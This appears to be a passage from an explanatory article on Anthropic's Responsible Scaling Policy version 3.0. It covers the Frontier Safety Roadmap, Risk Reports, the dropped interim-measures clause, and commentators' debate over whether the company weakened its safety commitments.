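- It must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals for its safety work. It calls these goals ambitious but does not treat them as hard commitments.
- It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and on any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The report explains whether the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.
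- It has made some further commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic also says it will try not to make a Roadmap goal less ambitious simply because the company can't meet it. Greenblatt had accused Anthropic of doing something close to lowering a goal in this way with the insider exemption. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported meeting two of its first goals by launching the planned research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It published another Risk Report in August.

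Version 3.0 of the policy has no section corresponding to the interim-measures clause, section 6.2, and Anthropic kept the same main sections in version 3.4. The old clause depended on a fixed ASL-3 standard that a model either met or did not meet. In its industry recommendations, Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe and leaves open how a developer achieves that safety. The change removed both the gap that Mushkatblat found and the section specifying when Anthropic should withdraw a model, delete its weights or pause training.

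Karnofsky, speaking for himself, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset people. He defended the change by arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The second claim fits version 2.0 of the policy better than version 1.0, which allowed such loosening only in an extreme emergency.

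In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking rather strong commitments. He argued that even if breaking them was the right decision, Anthropic should answer for that and for having made promises it was always going to break. Habryka partly agreed with both sides. He thought the old policy was obviously unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it.

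Karnofsky also maintained that version 3.0 preserved the goals of the earlier policy. In a second post under the same main title, Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that a company can always persuade itself that a model is safe if releasing it matters enough. He said Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. He concluded that it had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. Outside review partly addresses this concern, since Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested expert examine its Risk Reports for models that dramatically speed up AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust now has the power to approve that expert.
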